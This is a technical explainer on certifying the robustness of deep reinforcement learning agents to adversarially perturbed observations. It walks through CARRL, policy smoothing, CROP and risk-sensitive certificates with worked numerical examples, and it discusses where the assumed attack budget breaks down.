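An agent still has to act when its preferred action has no certificate. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true state lies within the budget of the reading $\hat{s}$. Their method, CARRL, considers the set $B(\hat{s})$ of all such states and chooses

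$$a = \arg\max_a \; \min_{s \in B(\hat{s})} Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is a deep Q-network's estimate of the return after action $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose a robot on its way to a goal receives a report that a pedestrian is standing to the left of its path. As in the researchers' simulator, it earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. The network's estimates might be:

| Action | At the reported position | Lowest over all possible positions | Highest over all possible positions |
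|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Turn right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

An ordinary agent would go straight, since it values going straight at 0.90 and turning right at 0.70. CARRL turns right, since the worst case is 0.60 for turning and −0.20 for going straight. It also certifies that the agent gives up at most 0.35 by not knowing where the pedestrian is, because no action can be worth more than 0.95 and turning is worth at least 0.60.

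CARRL can't run the network on infinitely many positions, so it works out the range of values each unit could take, layer by layer. Each unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. If a unit's input $z$ could be anywhere from −1 to 3, CARRL encloses the output between two straight lines, $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. This makes the calculation fast, but the bound can be lower than the true worst case, especially for a large budget. In the collision tests, one decision took 1.85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.30 for the network alone.

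In CartPole, an agent that balanced the pole for the full 200 steps lasted only 105 under attack, and CARRL brought it back to 200. In the collision tests, a larger assumed budget led to fewer collisions, but the reward fell sharply once that budget exceeded about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The best assumed budget was usually close to the attacker's real one, which a defender may not know.

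The attack in these tests was designed for an ordinary agent and didn't adapt to CARRL, so the recovered scores are not worst cases. The certificate assumes that the network's estimates are exactly right, and it covers only one decision. If the agent could lose 0.35 at every step, the discounted losses could add up to 35 with $\gamma = 0.99$, although the agent can't lose more than 1.25 in any episode of this task. Certifying the return requires a different method.

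### Adding noise to certify the return

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly. Their budget $B$ limits the Euclidean length of all changes in an episode taken together:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \;\le\; B.$$

With $B = 0.2$, the attacker could change one observation by 0.2 or each of 100 observations by 0.02.

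In *policy smoothing*, the agent adds random noise to every observation before the policy acts on it. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The researchers first run the agent many times without an attack and estimate the probability $p$ that an episode reaches some target return. They prove that under any attack within the budget, this probability is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$

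where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For $p = 0.9$ and $B = \sigma = 0.2$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.28, and $\Phi(0.28)$ is about 0.61. The agent therefore reaches the target in at least 61% of episodes, whatever the attacker does within the budget.

A one-step game shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the agent succeeds whenever the noise in one input is below $1.28\sigma$, which happens 90% of the time. If an attacker adds $B$ to that input, the agent succeeds only when the noise is below $1.28\sigma - B$. The probability of that is exactly the bound, so nobody can prove a better one from $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$ alone.

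| Budget $B$ divided by noise $\sigma$ | Guaranteed probability if $p = 0.90$ | Guaranteed probability if $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

More noise makes $B/\sigma$ smaller but also makes the agent's task harder. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.4 would raise the guarantee from 0.61 to 0.78 if $p$ stayed at 0.9. If the extra noise lowered $p$ to 0.7, the guarantee would instead fall to 0.51.

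The same bound also gives a certificate for the average return. One applies it to every possible target and adds up the results.

### Why an adaptive attacker needed a new proof

Researchers had already used this formula for image classifiers. There, the attacker makes one change before the classifier adds its noise, so the attack only shifts the centre of the bell curve. In an episode, the attacker can watch what the agent does. If the tank's pump starts after a reading near 1.2 metres, the noise probably lowered the reading, and the attacker can use that to choose the next change. Later changes then depend on earlier noise, so the observations under attack no longer follow a shifted bell curve, and the proof for classifiers doesn't apply.

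Kumar and colleagues close this gap in three steps:

1. They show that an attacker gains nothing from random choices, because some fixed rule does at least as much harm.
2. They consider the last two steps at which the attacker changes something. Given everything that has happened before, the remaining noise is equally spread in all directions, so the worst-case probability depends only on the combined length of the two changes. The attacker could make one change of that length at the earlier step instead.
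3. They repeat this until the attacker spends the whole budget on one number in the first observation. At that point the attacker has seen no noise, so the formula for a simple shift applies.

This means that an adaptive attacker can't push the probability below the bound for the simple attack on the first observation, though that attack isn't necessarily the best plan in a real task.

### Where the bound becomes useless

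Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four simulated tasks, running 10,000 episodes for each certificate to get 95% confidence. This took over an hour for a version of Pong that ends after one point, at about 0.4 seconds per episode, and nearly four hours for Freeway. In CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agents' certified average return was higher than what ordinary agents scored under attack, once the attack budget was large enough. The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the bound was too cautious or because their attack was too weak.

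For a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points, the certificate was no longer useful. An attacker who needs a budget of 0.2 to spoil one point needs only $0.2 \times \sqrt{21} \approx 0.92$ to spoil 21. With that budget and $\sigma = 0.2$, the formula lowers a probability of 0.9 to about 0.0005. The real damage is probably much smaller, because an attack on one point hardly affects the next. The formula can't include this because it has to hold for every possible environment.

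The water tank has the same problem. Suppose the controller adds noise of 20 centimetres, and the water stays within its limits in all of 10,000 undisturbed test episodes of 100 steps. We can then be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9997. An attacker who shifts every reading by eight centimetres uses a total budget of $8 \times \sqrt{100} = 80$ centimetres, or four times the noise, so the certificate guarantees safety in only about 28% of episodes. But this attack would move the typical level by only about eight centimetres, which is well within the limits. Someone who understands how the tank works can use that knowledge to prove much more than the certificate does, because its formula uses only $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$.

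### Certificates that use the environment

CROP offers two ways to certify the return, both with a budget $\varepsilon$ for each step instead of a total for the episode. The first resembles policy smoothing. Over $H$ steps, the total budget is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, and Wu and colleagues bound a percentile of the return instead of its average. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $H = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the median return under attack is at least as high as the 16th percentile of the return without an attack. Their proof treats the attacker's changes as a sequence fixed in advance, but the bound has the same form as the one Kumar and colleagues prove for adaptive attackers.

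The second way builds a return certificate out of action certificates. It averages the network's estimates over random noise and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. If the best action then has value $q_1$ and the second-best $q_2$, no change shorter than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big]$$

can alter the choice. With $\sigma = 0.2$, $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_2 = 0.6$, this distance is about 0.06. When the budget is larger than $r$, similar formulas for the other actions show which of them the attacker might be able to trigger. A program then follows every one of those actions to the next state, does the same there, and takes the lowest return at the end of any path.

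This search checks what would happen next, so it can handle steps where an action certificate fails. But it works only if the environment is deterministic and the program can simulate it. The number of paths can also grow exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million paths, although the program can skip repeated states and hopeless branches.

Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods. RADIAL-RL had the strongest certificates in Freeway, and the penalty by Zhang and colleagues, computed with convex relaxation, had the strongest in Pong. In Pong, the distance $r$ rose and fell regularly as the ball moved back and forth. The search gave useful bounds there only for small budgets. For many of the budgets tested, the certified minimum equaled the score under an actual attack, so that score is exactly the worst return an attack within the budget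 can cause. Some agents that scored the same under attack had very different certificates.

### Certificates that count rare disasters

A high average return can conceal occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

$$U = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

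where $G$ is the return. Suppose one agent always earns 4, while another earns 5 in nine episodes out of ten and −5 in the tenth. Both average 4. With $\beta = -0.2$, the first agent still has a value of 4, but the second has only 2.5. With $\beta = -0.6$, the second agent's value falls to −1.2.

The method adds noise to the observations, as policy smoothing does, and calculates how far an attack within the budget can move the probabilities of whole episodes. It then finds the lowest $U$ that any set of probabilities within that distance could give. This search reduces to an optimisation problem with two unknowns, which the program solves with a small sample of episodes. The program then uses a larger sample to calculate a bound that holds with 99% confidence. Its error formula implies that reducing the sampling error to 1% of the range of the averaged quantity takes about 26,500 episodes.

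Li and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only the first observation. The proof by Kumar and colleagues supports treating such an attack as the worst case for a Euclidean budget.

The researchers computed certificates for CartPole, the simulated spacecraft Lunar Lander and a machine-maintenance task. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified values than ordinary agents, particularly for large budgets. This was true even for the plain average return. Too much caution reversed the effect. In Lunar Lander, certified values rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

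The maintenance task suggests a reason. The agent observes how worn a machine is and can either repair it for a cost of 2 or wait until it fails and pay 5. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a reading that makes the machine look slightly less worn is less likely to delay a necessary repair. But an extremely cautious agent wastes money on repairs the machine doesn't need.

For the largest budgets, the certificates can guarantee little more than the worst possible return. The Lunar Lander experiments used noise of 0.05 and budgets of up to 1, which is 20 times the noise. At that ratio, the limit on the probabilities rules out almost nothing.

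### Nobody has checked the budget

All these proofs assume that the reading is within a certain distance of the true value. Suppose an engineer certifies the tank's controller for errors of up to eight centimetres, and someone holds the gauge's float 50 centimetres too low. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover an error that large. A valid signature doesn't help, because neither the certificate nor the signature checks the reading against the actual water level.

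Everett and colleagues suggest setting the budget for ordinary sensor noise to twice the standard deviation on the sensor's data sheet, which covers 95% of errors if they follow a bell curve. But the data sheet describes a sensor that is working normally, and an attacker can make the error as large as the equipment allows.

Policy smoothing also assumes that the attacker acts before the agent adds its noise. Hostile code at the network's input could cancel the noise after the agent adds it. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the attacker can alter each observation only once, when it arrives, and can't edit the agent's stored observations later. The probability $p$ comes from test episodes, so if those ran in a simulator, the guarantee applies to a real tank only to the extent that the tank behaves like the simulator.

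Redundant sensors can make the budget easier to justify. With three gauges, Marzullo's method keeps the error small even when one gauge is far off. If the interval it produces is four centimetres wide, the midpoint is at most two centimetres from the true value, so a certificate for errors of up to two centimetres applies to a controller that uses the midpoint. The engineer no longer has to assume a limit on how wrong a false reading can be, but still has to assume that no more than one gauge is false.
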